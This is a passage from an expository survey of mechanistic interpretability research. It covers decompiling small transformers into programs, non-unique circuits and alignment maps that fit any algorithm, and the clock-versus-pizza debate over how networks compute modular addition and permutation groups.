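The next step is to try replacing the remaining learned parts with primitives from a library. For select operations, one primitive, "key equals query", finds matching tokens, and another finds the position just before the current one. For MLPs, one primitive keeps only the largest entry of a vector. When no primitive fits, the researchers inspect the learned matrix or function directly. This happened often in the published programs, where primitives replaced 34% of the select operations and 19% of the MLP operations.

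Huang and colleagues choose the shortest program that matches the model on at least 90% of inputs. To match on an input, the program must make the same prediction as the model at every position that counted in training, so one wrong token in a long answer counts as a failure on that input. But a program could still pass while getting a rare exception to the rule wrong. The program may also contain new parts, since the method can refit an MLP as several smaller ones to reproduce the model's outputs. The match score measures agreement in outputs, while the evidence about the algorithm comes from the lines the method derived from the model's weights.

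### Programs for counting, brackets and copying

One of the tasks was to name the most frequent character in a string. The translations of a one-layer and a four-layer model had 56 and 16,201,616 lines, and pruning reduced both to the same three steps:

1. Average the token vectors over all positions, which gives each character's share of the string.
2. Use each share as the score for that character.
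3. Apply a softmax, so that the character with the largest share is the most likely answer.

For "abaca", excluding the special tokens at the ends, the shares are 0.6 for a and 0.2 each for b and c, so the program outputs a. It uses none of the select lines because every position counts equally.

A more surprising program handles strings of brackets nested at most four deep, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. At each position, the model has to list the symbols that could come next, which depends on how many brackets are open. Attention computes averages, so the program has each symbol's share of the tokens so far rather than a count. It converts shares to counts by using the start token, which occurs exactly once, as a unit. After the start token and "aab", the shares are 1/4 for the start token, 1/2 for "a" and 1/4 for "b". The share of "a" exceeds that of "b" by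 1/4, the share of one start token, so one bracket is open. Another "a" is allowed if fewer than four brackets are open, a "b" if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none is. The last part of the program is a learned function that no primitive replaced, and Huang and colleagues worked out these thresholds by examining its outputs.

To copy a list of distinct numbers, the program first labels each position with the number before it. It then finds the position whose label equals the current number and outputs the number there. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has just written 23, the program finds the position labelled 23 and outputs 6. Other researchers had already proposed this algorithm and found the same pattern, which they call an induction head, in language models.

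### Why could some models not be decompiled?

Huang and colleagues trained their models on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. For eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one model kept its accuracy on the longer strings, and decompilation extracted a program for all eight. No model generalised to longer strings on the other three tasks (parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols), and decompilation failed on them. Models generalised on 14 of 17 formal languages, and decompilation succeeded for nine of those 14 and none of the other three.

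The table compares some of these models.

| Task | Layers | Accuracy up to length 50 | Accuracy at lengths 101–150 | Decompiled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 100% | 0% | No |
| Counting from one number to another | 2 | 100% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Parity | 4 | 93.9% | 63.2% | No |
| Brackets up to depth 3 | 1 | 100% | 100% | No |
| Brackets up to depth 4 | 1 | 100% | 98.3% | Yes |

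Huang and colleagues argue that models that fail on longer inputs contain no short program to extract. The counting models fit this explanation. The method found a short program for the task in the two-layer model, but the one-layer model cannot be following that program if it fails on every long input.

The bracket models suggest a limitation of the decompilation method. The model for depth 3 handled long strings perfectly, and the models for depths 2, 4 and 12 all had readable programs. Decompilation failed at depth 3 because the model's outputs changed too much when the researchers made layer normalisation linear. The same problem explained all five cases in which a model generalised on a formal language but decompilation failed. One of the five may be an exception, because theory predicts the language has no simple program in a closely related version of RASP. That model's perfect score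 could mean the test strings were too easy.

Extraction may also fail because the program has to match the model on long inputs too, where a model that does not generalise may behave erratically. Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis for six models that were almost perfect on short strings but poor on long ones, requiring a match only up to length 50. Three of the six could then be decompiled, so these models contained a simple program for the inputs they handled well. For the other three, making layer normalisation linear still reduced the match to nearly zero.

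Pruning with ordinary layer normalisation removes the assumption that caused many of the failures. Even so, most of the models that had failed still needed a large share of their connections to reach a 90% match. This suggests that many of them have no short program, provided the pruning procedure would find a small set of connections if one existed.

The link between generalising and having a readable program also has exceptions. Huang and colleagues trained ten models with different random seeds for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. On the task of finding the majority bit in each of three interleaved bit strings, none of the ten generalised, but two could be decompiled. On copying with unique pairs of symbols, all ten generalised, but only seven could be decompiled.

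Whether a short program exists also depends on what counts as one line. The program for brackets recovers a count from shares, and the same method gives the number of ones in a string. Parity therefore has a short program if one line can be an element-wise function that computes whether that number is odd. For strings of up to 150 bits, though, the function has to switch its output as many as 150 times as the count rises, and the transformer did not learn to do this reliably.

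Recurrent networks can handle parity with two states. The transformers also failed to generalise on the fifth and sixth Tomita grammars, which depend on whether counts are divisible by two or three. Weiss and colleagues extracted the correct machines for both grammars from recurrent networks. A rule that is easy to extract from one architecture may therefore be hard to extract from another, because the second has not learned it in a compact form or has not learned it at all.

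Huang and colleagues have applied their method only to small models that each learned one task. They doubt that a simple program could describe a whole language model, but think language models may contain such programs for particular tasks.

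## Can several algorithms fit the same network equally well?

More than one program may match the same network. Méloux and colleagues studied how many explanations can fit, using networks small enough for a computer to try a very large number of candidate explanations. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

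Méloux and colleagues first tested every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to the output. When they deleted everything outside each circuit in turn, 85 of the circuits still computed XOR without errors.

They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. A neuron can stand for AND, for example, if its activations can be divided into zeros and ones that match the truth table for AND, given the interpretations of the neurons that feed into it. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

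Starting from candidate algorithms gave a similar result. Méloux and colleagues wrote down two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could correspond to the algorithms' intermediate gates. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, meaning that every swap gave the output the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, and the same algorithm could map onto several different groups of neurons.

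Redundancy is one way a network can contain several circuits. Suppose we combine the difference network and the counting network into one network that averages their outputs and answers 1 if the average is above ¼. If we delete either half, the average becomes 0 or ½, so every answer is still correct. Each half is therefore a perfect circuit, even though the two share no hidden units and use different algorithms.

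Swapping activations is a stricter test in this example. If the network follows the difference algorithm, then on the input (1,0), setting the unit for "a without b" to its value on (0,0) should change the answer to 0. The counting half of the network keeps the answer at 1 instead. But the 159 perfect mappings in the trained network show that swaps don't always narrow the candidate algorithms to one.

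The number of circuits overstates how much the explanations disagree, because two circuits count separately even if they differ only by one connection that has no effect. The count of interpretations leaves some out, because the search never assigned a gate to more than one neuron.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks trained to compute various logic gates. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

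Training a network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. With three units in each hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and did not change significantly beyond four. We would expect this if a network with more to compute has less spare capacity for redundant circuits.

### Does the problem disappear in larger models?

Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so fewer explanations might fit them equally well. Nobody can list every circuit in such a model, but finding two that explain the same behavior equally well is enough to show that the explanation is not unique.

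Méloux and colleagues looked for multiple valid circuits in a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. The network has two hidden layers of 128 units, followed by three layers of three units each. They searched only the small final part, using the activations that real images produce there, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each extends to a circuit for the whole network if we keep all the earlier layers. Realistic inputs therefore do not remove the ambiguity, though the part they searched was tiny.

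*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits remain non-unique in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but concludes that the different circuits perform the same function. This matters because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, which is a milder disagreement than one about the algorithm itself. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) adds a stricter definition to exclude near-duplicates, calling non-uniqueness strong only when two circuits both preserve the model's performance and share few connections.

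In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) exhaustively tested small groups of neurons in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered questions that required two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, which is France in this example. In most cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer ("France") above the final one ("Paris").

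Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. The full group changed the model's preference for 28 combinations of model and question. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a slight preference for the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between slight and stronger preferences after seeing some of the results, so the link with confidence is tentative. The experiment did not test what each neuron computes, so the two subsets may be redundant parts of a single algorithm.

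### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Méloux and colleagues matched variables to individual neurons or groups of neurons. Distributed alignment search allows more freedom by learning an alignment map, which transforms the activation before the swap and reverses the transformation afterwards. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

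- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Every layer is injective, so different inputs always have different activations.
- For every layer and every possible output, some activation at that layer makes the network give that output without a tie.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
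- The network solves the task.

The map in the proof works like a lookup table. Suppose a hidden layer in an XOR network gives each of the four inputs a different activation. We number the inputs from 1 to 4 and map the activation for input *i* to the code (*i*, *i*). The first entry stands for a variable in the algorithm, such as "a without b", and the second is the spare.

Replacing the first entry of base input *j*'s code with the first entry of source input *i*'s code gives (*i*, *j*). This code identifies both inputs, so we can look up what the algorithm would output after the same swap. When *i* and *j* differ, no input produces this code, so we can choose which activation it maps back to. We pick one that no input produces and that makes the network give the output we looked up. There are 12 such codes, and giving each its own activation keeps the map invertible.

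The same construction works for a countably infinite set of inputs, because there are more real numbers than inputs. Each entry of the code can therefore identify the entire input, and there are always enough unused activations for the mixed codes. The resulting map has an IIA of 100%, but the map itself contains the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

Injectivity allows the code to identify the input. The hidden layer of the difference network gives (0,0) and (1,1) the same activation, so no map can align it with an algorithm that has the variable "a AND b" at that point. A layer that discards information thus rules out some algorithms. The layers of standard language models don't rule out algorithms in this way if they are almost surely injective, as the theorem discussed earlier implies for exact activations.

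This leads to what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly. But if the maps are unrestricted, the researcher learns nothing about the network from finding an alignment.

### High scores on untrained networks

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists but doesn't show that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained nonlinear maps of different sizes, first on networks that determine whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results fit the early layers much better than the third. With nonlinear maps, it fit all three layers almost perfectly, so differences in fit no longer suggested where the network computes the algorithm's variables.

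The largest maps also reached an IIA above 80% on a network with random weights, which had learned no algorithm. Simpler maps gradually improved too as the network trained.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The candidate algorithm uses a single variable, the order in which the names appear, to choose the recipient. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. They also aligned it, though less accurately, with fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

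These models violate the theorem's last assumption, but the map can make up for what the model cannot do, because it is trained to produce the algorithm's answers and every swapped activation passes through it. Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, which suggests that the maps had partly learned the task.

Not every algorithm was easy to align. One candidate for the task with pairs of objects stores the first object unchanged and does everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map, on a task with yes-or-no answers. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small, because the layer does appear to contain the first object. Geiger and colleagues emphasise how hard it was to find the maps that the theorem guarantees. It was hard for this algorithm, but the perfect scores on random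 language models show that some meaningless alignments are easy to learn.

### Are linear maps restrictive enough?

The most common response is to keep alignment maps linear. Geiger and colleagues lend this choice some support by reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly. However, they also describe small recurrent networks that do, storing each symbol in a sequence as the direction of a vector and the symbol's position as the vector's order of magnitude. A linear map would also miss the hidden country feature in the BlueDot puzzle.

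Linear maps can also succeed for the wrong reason. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show how a map can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes inputs and one that changes outputs. Suppose an activation has two entries:

- *g* is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, and has no effect on the verb.
- *n* controls the verb, which is singular when *n* is negative and plural when it is positive.

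For "the man" and "the woman", *n* is −1, and the verb is singular. Suppose an invertible linear map replaces (*g*, *n*) with (*g*, *n* − *g*). The entries for "the man" become (−1, 0). Swapping in the first entry from "the woman" changes them to (1, 0), and reversing the map gives *g* = 1 and *n* = 1, which makes the verb plural. Gender appears to control the verb, but only because of the map.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever the inputs form sufficiently tight, well-separated groups along one direction and a second direction controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. The direction that controls the output can be one that the network uses on ordinary inputs, as *n* is here, unlike a dormant pathway.

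They then looked for these false features in real models. Each of their maps was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than the maps distributed alignment search normally uses. In Pythia-1B, such a map made the gender of a singular subject influence whether the model assigned a higher probability to a singular or plural verb. This result is unlikely to mislead anyone, because no one would propose that rule for English.

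The arithmetic example is more worrying because the proposed algorithm is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B solves more than 99% of two-digit additions, and it may do this by computing whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the value of this variable in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone did not produce this effect, but the slightly more flexible maps did, with high accuracy on additions outside their training data.

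Several findings suggest that the model does not use this feature. Within the two dimensions the map found, one direction separated additions with a carry from those without, while a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. The researchers could also train maps that used the difference between carrying and not carrying to change the answer by amounts other than 10. Removing both dimensions reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This last test is strong evidence but not proof, because language models sometimes compensate for missing parts.

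### Choosing between explanations that fit

Another response is to allow nonlinear maps but weigh their complexity against their accuracy. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA of a linear map rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, while an eight-layer nonlinear map scored near 100% from the start. The linear map looks more informative, and Sutter and colleagues share that intuition, but they say they cannot justify it formally. Researchers have no agreed way to decide how much extra accuracy would justify a more complex map, and the debate about probe complexity never settled the equivalent question. An untrained network can at least serve as a baseline, as it does for probes.

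Testing whether a map generalises is a more direct way to check for overfitting. For the task with names, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names, and its IIA was low on another set. A map that had found how the model represents the order of the names should have worked for the new ones too.

Geiger and colleagues base their reply to the theorem on this idea. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that fits under some map, but deny that every such algorithm explains the network well. One of their examples is a circuit that takes two pairs of inputs. It computes in one step whether the pairs have the same relation, meaning that both match or neither does, and copies the result to the output. It also has a variable for whether the first pair matches, which the output ignores. Comparing that variable with the output reveals whether the second pair matches, although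 the circuit never computes this separately. Under a suitable map, the circuit therefore implements the algorithm that first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results.

Geiger and colleagues would judge this explanation by what it predicts. Suppose a child can solve the task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and can also tell up from down. If the child compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too. They cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would respond to new versions of a task.

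With this approach, someone has to decide which new inputs make a valid test. More inputs of the same kind are not enough, because the false carrying feature passed the test on new additions. On very different inputs, the network may switch to another algorithm, in which case a failed prediction doesn't show that the explanation was wrong for the original inputs.

Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate, and they see little reason to reject a different algorithm because it needs one more neuron. They would also require researchers to account for the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out. This takes more work, and no one has proved that any particular set of tests leaves only one explanation.

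Several tests can also agree and still mislead. In a second experiment, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and the group had a similar influence on rephrased and new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions made almost no difference, because the activations hardly varied from one question to the next. The model depended on a nearly constant signal. Although the earlier results might suggest that the neurons store facts about capitals, there was no evidence that the signal contained anything about a particular city.

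Finally, researchers can accept any explanation that predicts and controls the network's behaviour, rather than require a unique one. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on these grounds in the dispute over dormant pathways. This standard is reasonable if the goal is control. But the false carrying feature also controls the model's answers, so meeting the standard doesn't show how the model normally adds.

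### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Sun and Toneva, avoids choosing an explanation for each network. It asks only whether two networks share an algorithm. Sun and Toneva treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, and they estimate this from samples:

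1. For each network, make variants by changing components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. The variants should still use the same algorithm.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn the hidden activations of one network into those of another.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.
4. Repeat with new variants and let *s* be the average number of networks, from 0 to 2, that are closer to their own variant.

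The score, called congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |*s* − 1|.

If both networks use the same algorithm, each should be as likely to be closer to the other as to its own variant, so *s* and congruity are both about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, *s* is 2 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on known algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six such algorithms in RASP. Four sort the list and compare the result with the correct sequence, and the other two use counting to detect duplicates. They built a transformer for each algorithm and generated 100 variants of each transformer with different weights and architectures. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone was little help in identifying which algorithm a network used.

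Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm and lower between networks with different ones. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group but only 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups, separating the two almost completely. Sun and Toneva suggest that congruity could therefore measure how similar two algorithms are. However, an intermediate score is harder to interpret when nobody knows the algorithms, since it could reflect a small difference in method or an imprecise measurement.

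Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of working out which of two people receives something. Earlier studies had found that models within each family use the same circuit but that the two families use different ones. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in one family also share an architecture and training data, which could by themselves make the activations similar. Two pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high scores, which they could not explain.

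They prove an upper bound on how much two algorithms can differ, which has the form

difference between algorithms ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between activations + error terms.

Here κ measures how much the networks that implement an algorithm can differ from one another. A very general description, such as "computes the right answer somehow", fits many different networks, so its κ is large and the bound is uninformative even if the activations are almost identical. If we allow every possible alignment map, κ is as large as it can be, by the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues. Sun and Toneva's method therefore still needs a restriction on the maps.

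The method also depends on knowing which components can change without affecting the algorithm. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this information from circuits that other researchers had found. If a model contains several valid circuits, a component outside one may belong to another, so the variants may depend on which circuit the researchers found.

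## Why did researchers find different algorithms in modular-addition networks?

Researchers know what rule a modular-addition network follows, but since 2023 they have disagreed about the algorithm it uses. Addition modulo p adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by p. For example, 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12, just as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. When p is small, researchers can check the network's outputs for every pair of inputs, so they disagree only about how it computes them.

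### Numbers on a circle

These networks usually learn to place numbers on circles. At frequency k, the number t becomes the point

(cos wt, sin wt), with w = 2πk/p.

With p = 12 and k = 1, this is an ordinary clock face, where each number is 30° after the last. With k = 5, the step is 150°. A network typically learns a handful of frequencies, each with its own circle, and these frequencies vary between training runs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces this variation to the random starting weights.

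### The clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found five such circles in a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They proposed that the network does the following at each frequency:

1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Multiply their coordinates to get the angle of the sum, using cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and the matching formula for the sine.
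3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The network then adds up the scores from all five frequencies, and only the correct answer gets the top score at every frequency. One frequency alone would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. At k = 1, an answer off by one scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At k = 52, which the network learned, the same wrong answer scores −0.97.

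This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those scores with the formula's values, the loss on test data fell. Removing the five frequencies lowered the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The algorithm later became known as the clock.

### The pizza

Step 2 requires multiplying one input by the other, which attention can do but a plain sum cannot. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one with constant attention, so it can only add the two inputs before its MLP. Both learned addition modulo 59 and placed numbers on circles.

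The network with constant attention averages the two points. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

For all pairs with the same sum, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, hence the name "pizza". The MLP then doubles the angle of the midpoint, so that both ends of a line stand for the same sum. The resulting score is

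|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The table shows the score of the correct answer modulo 12 at the lowest frequency, where w = 2π/12.

| Sum | Correct answer | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 8 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 3 + 8 | 11 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 3 + 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On a clock face, 3 and 9 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 1 and 7, and of 2 and 8, although these pairs have different sums. The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint, so it gives every possible answer to 3 + 9 a score of zero at this frequency. The clock algorithm instead adds the angles, 90° and 270°, to get 360°, which corresponds to the correct answer, 0.

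Adding more frequencies does not fully solve the problem modulo 12. The pizza factor for 3 and 9 is zero at every odd frequency, and even frequencies give the answers 0 and 6 the same score. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and pairs that are nearly opposite at one frequency can be close together at another.

Zhong and colleagues found the weakness that the pizza formula predicts. When they kept only one circle at a time in the network with constant attention, its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b. With its three main circles, that network reached 91.4% accuracy, while the network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three. They also measured distance irrelevance, which is how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation over all pairs. It should be low for a pizza, and it was 0.17 for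 the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the network with ordinary attention.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) note in *Grokking Can Be Steered* that the clock and pizza formulas each explain 81% of the variance in the other's scores (exactly 8/π² for one frequency). A good fit to one formula is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In Zhong and colleagues' single-circle tests, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance and the pizza formula about 99%. Comparing the two fits is informative, even though 75% alone might have looked like support for the clock.

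### How an MLP doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues established that the MLP doubles the angle by checking its output on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how it does this. Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency, and each has its own phase φ, the angle that sets where on the circle it responds most strongly. The phase in a neuron's output weights is almost exactly twice the phase in its input weights. With enough neurons spread around the circle, their total approximates the integral

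∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

taken over all phases. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. Yip and colleagues used this account to prove a limit on the MLP's error for all inputs without running it on each one, and they found the same pattern in another 150 transformers.

They also explained that some supposed pizza networks score closer to the clock formula because they make some use of a second frequency, twice the main one, which helps where the pizza algorithm fails. At frequency 2 on a 12-hour face, 3 and 9 land on the same point, so their midpoint is on the edge of the circle instead of at the centre. Zhong and colleagues had noticed these extra circles but thought they mattered little to the final answer. If a pizza network can correct its errors like this, the 95% fit in Nanda and colleagues' network does not prove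 that its attention multiplies the inputs.

### One algorithm described more generally

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They base their description of it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number is in both sets.

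A neuron can do something similar. At frequency 3 modulo 12, the numbers 0, 4 and 8 fall on the same point of the circle, so a neuron responds equally to all three. At frequency 5, no two numbers share a point, but 5 and 7 are the nearest neighbours of 0, so a neuron that responds most strongly to 0 responds only slightly less to them. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of neighbours an approximate coset. The network combines several frequencies, and the correct answer is the number that best fits all of them.

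They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their bound implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least an even chance of making every wrong answer score more than 10% below the correct one. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies.

To test the account, McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and both kinds of transformer with one to four layers, using many training settings and both prime and composite moduli. Most first-layer neurons were close to a sum of one wave in a and one wave in b, with the same frequency. Replacing neurons with fitted waves preserved accuracy across a wide range of settings, although later transformer layers also required waves in a + b. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 66, where exact cosets exist, the networks tended to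 learn frequencies that produce them.

However, McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an approximate coset is so broad that any neuron with a wave-shaped response satisfies it. Their evidence is therefore that neurons have wave-shaped responses and that a few frequencies are enough. They also do not know why adding a layer or learned embeddings so sharply reduces the number of frequencies, which is about half the modulus in one-layer networks without learned embeddings.

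### A pizza inside the clock

A later study looked at the same question in terms of shape. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) start from neurons whose input, before the ReLU, is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′).

If the phases φ and φ′ are always equal, this becomes

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

All the neurons at one frequency then depend on only two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, so the activations form a disc. If the two phases are independent, the neurons together encode the positions of a and b separately. This takes four numbers, and the activations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In either case, the activations at this point cannot form the clock's circle, which depends only on the angle of a + b.

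Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied this to the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in a group of neurons with the same frequency, and the activations formed a pizza disc. To compare four architectures, they then recorded which inputs most activated each neuron in 703 trained networks with one hidden layer. In transformers with either kind of attention, a and b were usually close in these inputs, as expected if the phases are nearly equal. Networks that received the two inputs side by side instead of added together did not have this pattern, and their activations formed a torus. They also counted the holes in the activations' shape for 100 training runs of each model with one to three layers, and again found the two kinds of transformer almost identical.

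This is strong evidence against the idea that attention computes the clock's angle before the MLP. It does not contradict all of Nanda and colleagues' findings, because they read cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b) from the activations after the ReLU and attributed the multiplication to attention and the MLP together. An MLP can still produce those values from a disc.

The transformers still differ in some ways. The distributions of their neurons' preferred inputs are close, but the difference is statistically significant. With ordinary attention, some neurons also contain a wave in a + b before the ReLU, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret as attention performing a small part of the multiplication. Another of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which compares how sensitive a score is to each of the two inputs, still separates the two types fairly well on average, though not in every case.

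The study also implies that a high distance irrelevance can rule out the pizza algorithm without establishing the clock algorithm. Sager and colleagues measured values around 0.98 in their networks and took this as evidence against the pizza. But those networks received their inputs side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that such networks score high because they form a torus.

### The same dispute over permutations

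The numbers modulo p form a group, a set whose elements can be combined and whose combinations can always be undone. Another group is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock to any finite group. Their algorithm assigns each element g a matrix ρ(g) so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Mathematicians call this assignment a representation, in a different sense from the representations in a network's layers. The score for answer c is

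trace[ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)],

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and c⁻¹ undoes c. If c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which gives the highest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score. In a network trained on S₅, the traces for two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores.

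Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same architecture on the same task but found instead that neurons sort permutations into cosets, such as the set of permutations that move object 1 to the same place. Suppose a neuron must detect whether the combined permutation moves an object from place 1 to place 5. This happens if the first permutation moves it from place 1 to some middle place and the second moves it from there to place 5. The neuron assigns a number to each possible middle place, positive for one input and negative for the other, so the numbers cancel only when the middle places match. Enough of these checks identify the combined permutation without any matrix multiplication.

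Across 128 networks for S₅ and 100 for S₆, over 99% of neurons showed at least some of this sorting. Removing the other neurons had no effect on accuracy in 126 of the S₅ networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%, as the coset account predicts. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well, because the number of cosets that two permutations share correlates with the traces.

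### Checking an explanation by proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. The matrices in these networks rearrange a small set of vectors. One set of 4 × 4 matrices for S₅ rearranges five evenly spaced vectors. A neuron's input weights depend on where a permutation sends one of these vectors. The weights are therefore built from matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. They are also constant on cosets, because they are the same for all permutations that send the vector to the same place. A complete circuit has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so at least 25 in this case.

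This also explained the earlier finding that networks learned one set of 4 × 4 matrices for S₅ much more often than another of the same size. The less common set needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
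2. Calculate how far its score for the correct answer exceeds its other scores.
3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count an input as proved correct if the lead in step 2 is larger than the limit in step 3.

Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations would prove its accuracy without needing any explanation of how it works. A useful explanation should therefore allow a faster proof, for example by using symmetry to check one case instead of many.

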